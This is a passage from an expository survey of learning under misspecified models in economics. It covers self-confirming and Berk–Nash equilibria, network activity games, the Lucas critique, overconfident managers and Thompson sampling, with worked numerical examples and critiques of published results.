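Agent 2 correctly plays less whenever another agent drops out, because the other agents' activity raises its own optimal activity. When all the effects are positive, as they are here, no agent is ever more active than in the Nash equilibrium. The bottom row is the most wasteful case, because everyone is inactive and every aggregate is zero, although any agent could earn 0.005 by playing 0.1 alone.

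The number of equilibria depends on what the agents consider possible and on the true weights. All the links here are friendly, so the 15 other equilibria exist only if agents think some links might be harmful enough to outweigh their own enjoyment. If every link instead has weight −0.6, the number falls to 13. For instance, there is no equilibrium in which exactly agents 1, 2 and 3 are active, because when agents 1 and 3 each play 0.1, agent 2's aggregate is −0.12 and agent 2 stays out even with correct beliefs.

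Battigalli and colleagues prove that, under similar limits on the weights, each of these equilibria is locally stable if the inactive agents are not on the verge of acting. Play then returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance to beliefs. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their initial beliefs, and the theory doesn't determine how likely each one is.

### When one payoff has to reveal two numbers

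Active agents can make lasting mistakes too if their payoff has another unknown part. Battigalli and colleagues add a global term, y_i, which is a constant γ times the sum of everyone else's actions:

payoff = α_i a_i − a_i²/2 + a_i x_i + y_i

On a platform, y_i could be the pleasure of having plenty to read, which a user gets without posting anything. Since y_i doesn't depend on a_i, the best reply is still α_i + x_i, and the Nash equilibria are the same as before. But y_i changes how much an agent can infer. An inactive agent's payoff is now y_i, so it learns the global term exactly but still learns nothing about x_i. An active agent knows α_i and its own action, so it can work out the sum a_i x_i + y_i, but not how much each term contributes.

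Let ŷ_i be the agent's belief about y_i. Its payoff confirms any pair of beliefs for which a_i x̂_i + ŷ_i equals a_i x_i + y_i, or equivalently

ŷ_i − y_i = a_i (x_i − x̂_i)

An agent that overestimates its local aggregate must underestimate the global term by a_i times as much. The two errors then cancel in the payoff, but the overestimate still affects the agent's action, which depends only on x̂_i.

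For example, suppose the others' actions are fixed and α = 1, x = 0.4 and y = 1. The best action is 1.4, which earns 1.4 − 0.98 + 0.56 + 1 = 1.98. If the agent instead believes that x̂ = 0.6 and ŷ = 0.68, it plays 1.6 and expects 1.6 − 1.28 + 0.96 + 0.68 = 1.96. Its true payoff is 1.6 − 1.28 + 0.64 + 1, which is also 1.96. The agent earns 0.02 less than it could in every round, but its payoff always matches what it expects, so the feedback never contradicts its beliefs.

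Other beliefs survive in the same way:

| Believed x̂ | Believed ŷ | Action | Payoff expected and received | Payoff forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.0 | 1.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.2 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 (true) | 1.00 (true) | 1.4 | 1.98 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.8 | 1.90 | 0.08 |

The table could have any number of rows, because every value of x̂ from zero to about 0.92 has a matching nonnegative ŷ. The loss is (x̂ − x)²/2, so small errors cause very little loss.

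This agent knows the payoff formula, and its model includes the true values, x = 0.4 and y = 1, which fit its feedback as well as the values it believes. Playing 1.6 again won't help it choose between the two pairs, but playing a different action once would.

The agent can also explain its beliefs with plausible assumptions about the network. If it thinks that ten other agents each play 1, its beliefs amount to weights that add up to 0.6 and a γ of 0.068, while the true values might be 0.4 and 0.1. Battigalli and colleagues show that such assumptions exist for every self-confirming equilibrium of this game in which at least two agents are active, provided the agents know only that actions and global effects can't be negative. Reasoning about the network therefore doesn't remove the error unless the agent knows more about the network than this.

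### Agents who think they are linked to everyone

People who misjudge their place in a network tend to make errors in a particular direction. Battigalli and colleagues consider agents who know γ and know that every link has the same positive weight w, but who are all certain that everyone is linked to everyone else. Let L_i be the total activity of agent i's true neighbours and G_i the total activity of all the other agents. The agent's payoff reveals a_i w L_i + γ G_i. Because it thinks that L_i and G_i are the same number, it infers the value

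s_i = (a_i w L_i + γ G_i) / (a_i w + γ)

and plays α + w s_i. This s_i is a weighted average of the two true totals. For an agent who isn't linked to everyone, it is larger than L_i, so the agent does more than its best reply.

The size of the error depends on γ/w. If the global effect is relatively weak, s_i is close to L_i and everyone plays nearly the Nash equilibrium of the real network. If it is relatively strong, s_i is close to G_i and everyone behaves as though the links they imagine were real. Battigalli and colleagues prove both limits for w below 1/(n−1) and show that activity increases with γ/w between them.

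An agent that is certain of a false network has a misspecified model, because it has ruled out the true network. But the error persists because the false network fits the feedback perfectly, not because the model is misspecified. The false network would fit just as well if the agent had considered the true one.

In the line with w = 0.2 and γ = 1, the end agents play 0.1652 and the middle agent plays 0.1661. If all three were linked to each other, each would play 0.1667. The middle agent makes no mistake, since it is linked to everyone, but it plays more than its usual 0.1522 because its neighbours play more too.

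The errors can be far larger if the agents don't know w and γ. Suppose each agent believes that its local aggregate equals its global term, although in a fully linked network of this kind the local aggregate would be only a fifth of the global term. Solving the equilibrium equations gives actions of 1.562 for the ends and 1.663 for the middle, more than nine times what fully linked agents would play. (The published figures are slightly higher, at 1.569 and 1.679.) The agents' beliefs reinforce each other because when one agent posts more, the others' global terms rise. The others credit part of the rise to their own followers and post more, which raises the first agent's global term in turn.

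These mistakes can make everyone better off. The table compares the total payoff of the three agents under different beliefs, again with α = 0.1, w = 0.2 and γ = 1:

| What the agents believe | Ends play | Middle plays | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' activity helps only through the global term (x̂ = 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.623 |
| The truth (Nash) | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.855 |
| Everyone is linked, with w and γ known | 0.165 | 0.166 | 1.023 |
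| Local aggregate equals global term | 1.562 | 1.663 | 8.31 |
| Highest possible total, not an equilibrium | 4.324 | 5.559 | 14.92 |

An agent that overestimates its local aggregate while the others' actions stay fixed always lowers its own payoff, as in the example with 1.96 and 1.98. But when all effects are positive, each agent's activity benefits the others, and no agent takes this into account. They are all less active in the Nash equilibrium than would be best for the group, and a shared overestimate moves them towards that level. When everyone in the line believes that everyone is linked, each end agent's payoff rises from 0.291 to 0.340 and the middle agent's from 0.272 to 0.344. The opposite error, in the top row, lowers the payoffs of both the agents who make it and their neighbours.

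Battigalli and colleagues show that when one agent attributes more of its feedback to local effects, no agent's equilibrium action falls. They infer that a platform that profits from activity has an incentive to make users overestimate how much they are followed. But they warn that if agents overestimate local effects too much, learning may not converge and activity may rise to whatever limit the agents face. Real users may err in the opposite direction. Bernstein, Bakshy and colleagues found that Facebook users underestimate their audience, which in this model would tend to make them post too little.

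### The Lucas critique

Beliefs that fit the data under current conditions are often useless for predicting what happens when conditions change. Suppose the platform offers, for a fee, not to hide the posts of the user who plays 1.6 and believes that x̂ = 0.6 and ŷ = 0.68. Hiding the posts from followers would reduce x to zero but leave y at 1. The user expects that, if the posts were hidden, the best response would be to cut back to 1 and earn 1.18, a loss of 0.78, and will therefore pay up to 0.78 for protection. The true payoff would be 1.5, so the protection is worth only 0.46. The user would discover the error only by refusing to pay and then earning more than expected.

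The general problem is known in economics as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour in response to the policy. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a ruler and a peasant. The peasant can eat the seed corn, which is worth 1 to the peasant and nothing to the ruler, or plant it and grow 4 units. A low tax takes 1 of these units and a high tax takes all 4. The ruler has promised to set the high tax only in wartime, and the chance of war is one half. Planting gives the peasant 1.5 on average, so the peasant plants, and the ruler collects 2.5 on average.

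After some generations, an econometrician compares tax rates with revenue and finds that revenue was 1 when the tax was low and 4 when it was high. The econometrician therefore recommends a permanently high tax. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero. The estimates were accurate only while the peasant expected the tax to be low half the time.

This mistake is costly, but the loss shows up in the treasury, and the ruler will presumably correct it. Fudenberg and Levine point out that the opposite mistake, in which a false belief prevents a good policy, can last much longer because it produces no evidence against the belief. In their simplified version of a model of American inflation, a policymaker gains 2 from low unemployment and 1 from low inflation. Unemployment will be low whatever the policymaker does, but the policymaker believes that low inflation would cause high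 unemployment and so expects it to yield only 1. The policymaker therefore chooses high inflation and gets 2, exactly as expected, without learning that low inflation would yield 3.

Whether people stay stuck with wrong beliefs depends on how much their circumstances vary. Sargent, Williams and Zha, whose model this example simplifies, concluded that a self-confirming equilibrium explains neither the accelerating inflation of the 1970s nor its steep fall in the 1980s. A model in which the government gradually corrected its beliefs fitted the record better. Fudenberg and Levine are also sceptical of an early theory by Frank Hahn, in which firms keep their prices fixed because they wrongly expect any change to reduce profits. Real firms' prices vary a little all the time, and the results should lead firms at least to the best price near their current one.

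Small variations can also mislead. In another example, an international agency makes two countries grant monopolies to a foreign investor. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency's records show that a country's investment produces nothing without a monopoly, and a total benefit of 3 or 6 with one. Although the agency has plenty of data on refusals, it has never seen both countries refuse at once. If they did, the investor would have nowhere better to go, and each country's investment would produce 4.

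Laboratory experiments allow a rough estimate of how much money players lose through such ignorance. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Responders who reject a low offer knowingly give up money. Proposers also lose money when a different offer would have been more profitable, but they can't know this without trying other offers. Fudenberg and Levine report that the proposers' unknowing losses are three to five times as large as the responders' knowing ones. Subjects usually play only about ten rounds, though, so some of these proposers may not have finished learning.

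## Berk–Nash equilibrium: the best-fitting hypothesis in a wrong model

The proposers in the ultimatum game could have discovered a more profitable offer by making it. Experimenting helps less when an agent's model excludes the truth, because the agent then treats each new observation as evidence for some false hypothesis. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out which false hypothesis an observer ends up believing when the observer has no influence on the data. Economists have since extended his result to agents whose actions affect what they observe.

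### An observer with the wrong list

Let q(y) be the true probability of observing y, and q_θ(y) the probability that hypothesis θ gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and θ is

KL(θ) = sum over y of q(y) × log(q(y) / q_θ(y))

This is the average margin, on a logarithmic scale, by which the true distribution predicts the data better than the distribution implied by θ. It is zero if the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise.

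The learner watching a fair coin considers only 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% as possible chances of heads. The divergences of these hypotheses are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, respectively. Each toss changes the logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses by, on average, the difference between their divergences. For 60% against 30%, that difference is 0.067, which gives the earlier odds of nearly 800 to 1 after 100 tosses.

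Berk's theorem covers independent observations from a fixed distribution and a learner who starts with some belief in every hypothesis. Under mild technical conditions, the learner's beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence, and the probability of any closed set of other hypotheses goes to zero. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo prove, this probability falls exponentially, at a faster rate the worse those hypotheses fit. If the learner's hypotheses include the true one, its divergence is zero, the smallest possible value, so the theorem also covers ordinary successful learning.

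The numerically closest hypothesis doesn't always have the smallest divergence. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, hypotheses of 60% and 90% are equally far off, but their divergences are 0.050 and 0.092. The learner ends up certain of 60%, because tails come up far more often than they would under the 90% hypothesis.

Two hypotheses can also tie for best fit. Suppose the coin is fair and the list contains only 25% and 75% as the chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so from an even start the odds are 3 to the power of heads minus tails. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it makes the learner almost certain, because 3 to the power of 100 is a 48-digit number. But a lead in fair coin tossing always disappears eventually and the other side goes ahead, so the learner is nearly certain most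 of the time yet changes its mind infinitely often.

### When actions generate the data

Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who bids for goods of unknown quality. Suppose the goods are cars, each worth between $0 and $10,000 to its seller, with every value equally likely, and $3,000 more to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid above their own value. The buyer knows how often sellers accept each bid, but thinks the quality of the cars they can get doesn't depend on the bid. Higher bids actually attract better cars.

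A buyer who expects cars to be worth v on average thinks the best bid is v/2. At first the buyer correctly believes that the average across all cars is $8,000, and bids $4,000. Only sellers who value their cars at less than $4,000 accept, so the cars bought are worth $5,000 to the buyer on average. The buyer lowers the estimate to $5,000 and the bid to $2,500, and the cars bought are then worth $4,250 on average. The next bid is $2,125, and the bids converge to $2,000, where the cars bought are worth $4,000 on average.

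At that point the cars are worth what the buyer expects, and the bid is optimal given this expectation. But the best bid is $3,000, which would raise the average profit per attempt from $400 to $450. The buyer cannot discover this from any estimate of quality that ignores the bid, even though the estimate of $4,000 perfectly predicts the results of bidding $2,000.

Esponda and Pouzo introduced the general definition in 2016. Let σ be the share of the time that an agent takes each action. For each hypothesis, average the divergence over the actions in σ, and let Θ(σ) be the set of hypotheses for which this average is smallest. Then σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the agent could hold a belief that meets two conditions:

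1. Every action in σ is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses in Θ(σ).

The definition is deliberately circular. An agent's action determines which data it sees, the data determine which hypothesis fits best, and that hypothesis must make the same action optimal. In a game, each agent's feedback depends on everyone's actions, so these conditions must hold for all agents at once.

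### Weak and strong identification

Several hypotheses in Θ(σ) can tie for the best fit. The strategy σ is weakly identified if they all predict the same distribution of feedback after every action that σ includes. It is strongly identified if their predictions also match for every other action the agent could take.

If the agent's model contains the truth, the smallest possible divergence is zero, so every hypothesis in Θ(σ) exactly predicts the feedback from the actions in use. This is the consistency condition for a self-confirming equilibrium, so any Berk–Nash equilibrium of a correct model is self-confirming. If σ is also strongly identified, the best-fitting hypotheses agree with the truth about the unused actions too. The agent then knows the expected payoff of every alternative, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is a Berk–Nash equilibrium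 of a correct model, supported by belief in the truth.

It also follows that a correct model is always weakly identified. Beliefs can swing forever between 25% and 75% only when the model is wrong.

| | Strongly identified | Not strongly identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Model contains the truth** | A learner watches a fair coin and has 50% on its list. It becomes certain of the truth. In a game, settled behaviour is a Nash equilibrium. | The middle agent in the line expects an aggregate of −0.15 and does nothing. It can stay inactive forever, in a self-confirming equilibrium that is not Nash. |
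| **Model excludes the truth** | A learner watches a fair coin with 25%, 30%, 60% and 90% on its list. It becomes certain of 60%. In a game, behaviour that settles is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, usually with mistaken actions. | A learner watches a fair coin with only 25% and 75% on its list. Its beliefs never settle. If the tied hypotheses agreed about the actions in use, behaviour could settle while beliefs about other actions stayed open. |

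The bottom row includes firms that leave their rivals out of their models and agents who replace a complicated network with a simple one that cannot reproduce it.

### Blaming the environment

In Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, the false assumption is a person's opinion of themselves. Imagine a manager who decides how much freedom to give a subordinate. In one of their specifications, average output is

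s + θ − L(a − θ)

where s is the manager's skill, θ is the quality of the subordinate and a is the manager's action. The right amount of freedom equals θ, and L is the loss from giving too much or too little. The manager sees total output, with some random noise, but none of the terms behind it.

Let L be half the distance between a and θ. The theorems need a smooth function, but rounding off the corner at zero hardly changes the numbers. The true values of s and θ are both 0, so the best action is 0 and produces an average output of 0. The manager is right about θ at first but will always believe that s is 1.

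To follow the learning by hand, suppose the manager keeps each action long enough to learn its average output before revising the estimate of θ and acting on it.

| Belief about θ, and action | Output expected | Output received | New belief about θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.67 |
| −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −1.11 |
| −1.11 | −0.11 | −0.56 | −1.41 |
| −1.41 | −0.41 | −0.70 | −1.60 |
| At rest: −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

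In the first row the manager expects 1 and gets 0. The manager never doubts their own skill, so they conclude that the subordinate is worse than expected. An estimate of −0.67 for the subordinate explains the result exactly, because it implies that the subordinate is weak and has also had too much freedom. The manager tightens control, expecting output to rise from 0 to 0.33. Tighter control instead reduces output to −0.33, which looks to the manager like further evidence against the subordinate.

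If the manager had been unable to change the action, the estimate would have stopped at −0.67 and output would have stayed at its maximum. Responding to the evidence triples the error and lowers output by 1 unit in every period. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally under their main assumption, that greater skill does not call for a higher action while a better environment does. They also show that, under further conditions on how output varies, beliefs and actions converge with probability one to the resting point when the manager updates by Bayes' rule after every observation.

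Raising the stakes makes the outcome worse. When mistakes are more harmful, the manager's own mistakes lower output by more, and the manager blames the subordinate for that too. If L is k times the distance, with k below 1, the manager settles at −1/(1−k) and loses k/(1−k) per period. The loss is 1 when k is 0.5, 4 when k is 0.8, and 9 when k is 0.9.

Underestimating oneself is much less dangerous. If the manager believes s is −1, output is better than expected, and the manager credits the subordinate and grants too much freedom. This lowers output, which reduces the manager's optimism about the subordinate. With k at 0.5, the estimate stops at 0.67 and the loss is 0.33. Heidhues and colleagues show that in this specification the loss from underconfidence never exceeds the underconfidence, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the overconfidence.

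An overconfident person may also give up too easily. Suppose the manager could leave for another job worth −0.5. At first this looks much worse than managing the team. Once the manager expects −1 from the team, leaving looks better, although the team could produce 0 under a different policy.

Failure to identify s and θ separately can protect an agent from this spiral. Suppose the manager instead chooses how hard to work, and output depends on that effort and on the sum s + θ. The manager still overrates s by 1 but compensates by underrating θ by 1, so the sum is right and so is the effort. Heidhues and colleagues prove that people with false beliefs about their ability always end up acting optimally only if their long-run behaviour is the same as in a problem like this, where output depends on ability and environment through a single combined quantity. In the first version of the example,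 the offsetting error in θ still leads to the wrong choice, because θ also determines how much freedom is best.

In equilibrium, the manager's forecasts are right on average, and the remaining errors look like ordinary noise. The coin learner is certain that the chance of heads is 60%, but it sees heads only half the time. Both have reached the best fit available to them, but only the coin learner has visible evidence that every hypothesis on its list is wrong.

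It is less clear how common the spiral is outside the theory. Heidhues and colleagues mostly point to descriptions of similar patterns, such as the "set-up-to-fail syndrome" in management research, in which a disappointed manager tightens control, which demotivates the employee. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* tested the idea in the laboratory and found that letting biased people experiment and gather new information did not help them and in some cases made their beliefs worse.

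### When several such learners interact

Other people's mistakes can amplify one's own. Esponda and Pouzo present a game by Ba and Gindin in which two partners choose efforts a_1 and a_2, and each receives

(s + a_1 + a_2 + a_1 a_2) × θ

minus the cost of their own effort. Let the cost be the square of the effort, and let s and θ both be 1. If the partners know this, each chooses an effort of 1 and earns 3.

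Now suppose both are sure that s is 2. They see disappointing results, conclude that effort pays badly, and work less. Each partner's lower effort also makes the other's effort less worthwhile. They settle on the belief that θ is 0.70, with efforts of 0.54 and earnings of 2.09. If only one partner were overconfident and the other kept working at 1 regardless, the overconfident partner would reduce effort only to 0.78.

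These partners observe each other's efforts, whereas the players in Murooka and Yamamoto (2023) see only the joint outcome and must infer the others' actions. In the version that Esponda and Pouzo summarise, each player assumes that everyone else has the same beliefs, calculates the implied equilibrium, and plays their part in it. The player then updates their estimate of θ from the outcome, their own action and the other player's calculated action.

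The error of one player can then spread to another who has made no mistake about s. Suppose that in the effort game partner 1 thinks s is 2, partner 2 knows that it is 1, and each assumes the other agrees with them. Solving for the point where both predict output correctly gives the following:

| | Belief about s | Belief about θ | Own effort | Effort the other is assumed to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
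| Partner 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Partner 2 | 1 (true) | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Partner 2 doesn't realise that partner 1 is working less, and so attributes the missing output to a low return to effort. In this game the two errors cancel, and 0.84 is partner 2's true best reply. Partner 1's effort is not a best reply, because the best reply to 0.84 is 0.92.

Murooka and Yamamoto's general result is more worrying than the example. Under certain technical assumptions, beliefs have no chance of staying near the true θ, however small the initial misspecification. The result depends on those assumptions, since in the effort game a tiny overestimate of s would still leave a resting point very close to the truth.

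### When behaviour settles and when it cycles

If an agent's actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Once the action has nearly stopped changing, the data come from nearly the same distribution each time. Beliefs then concentrate on the hypotheses that fit that distribution best, much as in Berk's theorem. The agent would abandon the action if it weren't optimal under some belief over those hypotheses. This argument doesn't guarantee that the actions converge.

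Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the problem with an example adapted from Yaw Nyarko (1991), in which a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns 68 and the high price earns 20. The monopolist believes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values, α = 42 and β = 4, are both outside these ranges.

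Suppose the monopolist charges 2 for a long time. The only values that fit sales of 34 are α = 40 and β = 3, which imply sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist switches to it. But after a long time at the high price, every hypothesis that fits sales of 2 implies revenue of between 53 and 60 at the low price, much more than the 20 the monopolist earns at the high price. So the monopolist switches back, and never settles on either price.

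The share of the time that the monopolist charges the high price converges to 1 in 36. With data in these proportions, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 10/3, which makes the two prices look equally profitable. So the equilibrium predicts how often the monopolist charges each price, not a single price that it settles on. More generally, if the shares of the actions converge and the limit is weakly identified, that limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Without weak identification, the agent may justify different actions by different beliefs.

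Having only two prices contributes to the cycling, since the monopolist must jump from one to the other. *Convergence in models of misspecified learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2021) studies a setting where actions and the unknown state vary continuously and a single number summarises the agent's beliefs. It proves that beliefs and actions then converge with probability one, under fairly mild conditions. There may be several limits, though, and early observations can determine which one the agent reaches. The paper also shows that convergence can easily fail without continuity.

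Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack proved in 2021 that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, an equilibrium action is robustly stable exactly when it is the only optimal action for every belief over the hypotheses that best fit the data it generates. An agent who starts with beliefs close enough to those hypotheses will then very probably settle on that action, even if the agent is patient and values experiments. In some misspecified models, however, a patient agent's behaviour never settles because the agent always sees some benefit in another experiment, where a short-sighted agent would stop.

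Even when beliefs converge, a small error in the model can lead them far from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo describe a case from Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which a person tests their own talent. Suppose the chance of success is 0.30 plus effort times talent, but the person thinks the constant is 0.29. Talent is either 0.2 or 0.4, and the true value is 0.2. As the person becomes more certain about their talent, they put less effort into testing it. At an effort of 0.05, the true chance of success is 0.31. The person's model predicts 0.30 if talent is low and exactly 0.31 if it is high. So whenever the person is almost convinced that their talent is low, the evidence favors high talent, and only certainty of high talent is stable.

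### Acting on a random draw from one's beliefs

All these agents choose whatever looks best given their beliefs, but many firms and platforms use algorithms that add some randomness to keep exploring. Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random each period, according to the current probabilities, and acts as though it were true. This works well when one of the hypotheses is true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what happens when none is, for two hypotheses and two actions.

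If the hypotheses recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which of them fits better after each action. If one hypothesis fits better after both actions, the algorithm becomes certain of it. Alternatively, each hypothesis may fit the data from its own recommended action better than the other hypothesis does, or each may fit it worse.

Both can happen to a firm that misjudges how sensitive its customers are to price. For example, two firms each consider a high-demand and a low-demand model. The first firm's true average sales are 7.5 minus the price, but its models are 12 minus twice the price and 8 minus twice the price. The second firm's true average sales are 15 minus twice the price, but its models are 12 minus the price and 8 minus the price. Both firms' sales also include random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

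| Firm | Price | Model that recommends it | True average sales | High-demand model predicts | Low-demand model predicts | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates sensitivity | 3 | High | 4.5 | 6 | 2 | High |
| | 2 | Low | 5.5 | 8 | 4 | Low |
| Underestimates sensitivity | 6 | High | 3 | 6 | 2 | Low |
| | 4 | Low | 7 | 8 | 4 | High |

The first firm has one Berk–Nash equilibrium at each of the two prices, and a third in which it charges each price half of the time. Dai and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling always settles on a single price, and that which one is random. The odds depend on the initial beliefs, and early sales strongly influence the outcome. If the initial beliefs give both hypotheses equal probability, the two prices are equally likely because the example is symmetric. Half of such firms would therefore charge 2 forever and earn 11 per period, although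 a price of 3 would earn 13.5. Exploration is supposed to prevent this, but it dies out because the algorithm draws a hypothesis less often as the probability assigned to that hypothesis falls.

Dai and colleagues call this regime self-confirming, but the limits are not self-confirming equilibria in the usual sense. A firm that is certain of the high-demand model keeps predicting sales of 6 but selling 4.5. This feedback contradicts its belief, and the firm keeps the belief only because no other hypothesis on its list fits the data better.

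The second firm's beliefs and prices never settle, even though the market doesn't change. When it trusts the high-demand model, it charges 6 and sells so little that the low-demand model looks better, and the reverse happens at 4. The long-run share of time its beliefs spend at each level is still predictable. In this example the evidence against each model is equally strong, so the firm charges each price half of the time. On average it earns 5 less per period than it would by always charging 4, because the low price earns 28 and the high price 18.

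If this firm considered every possible intercept instead of only 12 and 8, and always charged the price that looked best, it would settle at a price of 5 with an estimated intercept of 10. It would sell the 5 units it expected to sell, but its price would still be higher than the best price of 3.75.

Dai and colleagues also ask how likely the algorithm is to keep fluctuating among a larger number of hypotheses. This requires a mixture of beliefs at which the evidence for and against all of them balances. If the average effects of the evidence are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, such a mixture exists with probability 2^(1−m) for m hypotheses, which is 1 in 2 for two hypotheses but only 1 in 512 for ten. With a long list, the algorithm will usually discard most of the hypotheses, then either settle on one of the rest or fluctuate among a few.

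## Simplified models of a network: when they change behaviour

The firm that settles on a price of 5 needs to know how sales respond to its price. An agent in the line has an easier task because its own action isn't part of its aggregate. It only has to forecast one number, and a crude model might do that as well as the true one. People with hundreds of contacts almost have to use crude models, so it matters which ones change their behaviour.

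### Three ways to explain a total

Zhu and Han's agents see only a noisy total, and each explains it with a model that has a single coefficient θ_i:

- constant: x_i = θ_i
- mean-field: x_i = θ_i × the average action in the population
- local: x_i = θ_i × the average action of a few neighbours

The mean-field model takes its name from physics, where a single average replaces many separate interactions. The local model suits someone who pays attention to only a few friends.

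Zhu and Han look for a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally on the coefficient that best fits its signals. Let r_i be the quantity that the coefficient multiplies, which is 1 in the constant model. If the noise is normal and the agent knows its variance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a coefficient is

(x_i − θ_i r_i)² / (2 × variance of the noise)

This is zero when θ_i r_i = x_i, so in equilibrium the agent's forecast must equal its true aggregate, which is Zhu and Han's consistency condition. With the constant model, the agent fits θ_i = x_i and plays its best reply, α_i + x_i. Zhu and Han correctly conclude that agents with constant models play the Nash equilibrium even though they know nothing about the network.

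They also claim that attending to only a few neighbours moves the equilibrium away from Nash. They calculate the new equilibrium by replacing the true weights with a reduced set that covers only the watched neighbours, but this conflicts with their consistency condition. An agent with a local model plays α_i + θ_i r_i, and the condition makes θ_i r_i equal to x_i, so the agent plays α_i + x_i again. The same substitution works for the mean-field model. All three models therefore give the Nash equilibrium, as long as the coefficient can take any value, r_i isn't zero, and the agent regards r_i as outside its control.

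### Watching one neighbour out of two

For example, if the middle agent in the line of three watches only agent 1, it fits a coefficient of 0.4. This is twice the true weight and exactly makes up for the neighbour it ignores, so the agent still expects an aggregate of 0.0522 and plays 0.1522.

In the system that Zhu and Han print, the middle agent puts a weight of 0.2 on agent 1 and none on agent 3. The middle agent then plays m = 0.1 + 0.2e, where e is the action of each end agent, and each end agent still plays e = 0.1 + 0.2m. The solution is 0.125 for all three. At these actions, the middle agent would predict an aggregate of 0.025 but observe 0.05. A coefficient of 0.4 would fit its signals perfectly, so 0.2 isn't the best fit and the solution isn't a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

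The error affects what Zhu and Han call the value of misspecification, which is the difference in total cost between the Berk–Nash and Nash equilibria as a share of the cost at Nash. They prove that this value is at most a constant times the distance between the true weights and the reduced ones. In the line, moving everyone to 0.125 would lower the total payoff from 0.0286 to 0.0266, a value of 7%. For agents who refit their coefficients, the value is zero however many neighbours they ignore, so the bound holds but is uninformative. In Zhu and Han's simulation, 12 agents each watch about three others, who account for roughly 30% of the interaction. Ignoring the other 70% should not change these agents' total cost once play has settled.

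The choice of model does matter while play is adjusting. Suppose agent 1's α rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Before anyone else reacts, agent 1 plays 0.1804 and the middle agent's aggregate becomes 0.0622. The table shows what the middle agent would forecast if it saw the new action first, and how its coefficient changes once play settles again.

| Middle agent's model | Coefficient before | Forecast after agent 1's change | Coefficient after play settles |
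|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0522 | 0.0522 | 0.0630 |
| Average of both neighbours | 0.4 | 0.0622 | 0.4 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.4 | 0.0722 | 0.345 |
| Agent 3 only | 0.4 | 0.0522 | 0.475 |

Only the second forecast is right, and only because the two true weights happen to be equal. But whichever of these models it uses, the middle agent ends up playing its new Nash action, 0.1630, once its new data outweigh the old.

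Zhu and Han also propose that a designer could steer agents by shifting their signals, which they call cognitive arbitrage. Suppose a platform adds 0.05 to the middle agent's signal. With any of the three models, the agent fits the inflated signal and acts as if its α were 0.15. It ends up playing 0.2065 and the end agents play 0.1413, which raises the total payoff by 8% but lowers the middle agent's payoff by 5%. Zhu and Han use the reduced weights to derive the best shifts for a limited budget, but a designer facing agents who refit would need the true weights. The method also works on agents with constant models, so it exploits their trust in the signal. An agent who also saw its payoff would expect 0.0213, receive 0.0110 and have reason to distrust the signal. *The Architecture of Illusion* (2026) considers a planner who instead chooses how much of the network people can see. When people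 work harder because others do, hiding information can maximise total effort, since people who see little overestimate how sophisticated their opponents are.

### When the coefficient can't adjust

Simplified models change behaviour if something prevents the coefficient from reaching the value that fits. If the middle agent is certain that its coefficient on agent 1 is no more than 0.3, it settles on 0.3 and plays 0.1383. In every round, it then expects an aggregate of 0.0383 but observes 0.0511. In Esponda and Pouzo's example, a monopolist keeps switching between prices of 2 and 10, and the ranges it allows for its two parameters similarly exclude the pair that would fit sales at both prices. Zhu and Han's printed system is correct for an agent that is certain the coefficient is 0.2 and never reconsiders.

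If agent 1 quits, its action is zero, so a middle agent who watches only agent 1 must predict an aggregate of zero, whatever its coefficient. It plays 0.1, although agent 3 is giving it an aggregate of 0.024. An agent with the simpler constant model would predict this aggregate correctly.

People can also fix the coefficient without realising it, by assuming that the people they see are typical. People's friends have more friends, on average, than people in general do, because someone with many friends appears in many people's circles (the friendship paradox). If well-connected people are also more active, most people see an unusually active sample. Suppose someone's friends play 2 on average, the whole population plays 1, and the aggregate that matters is 0.4 times the population average. A person who fits a coefficient to the friends' actions will arrive at 0.2 and correctly expect an aggregate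 of 0.4, while a person who takes the friends as typical will multiply their average by 0.4 and expect 0.8. *The Friendship Paradox and Systematic Biases in Perceptions and Social Norms* (2016) models people of the second kind, who respond to their friends' actions although their payoffs depend on everyone's.

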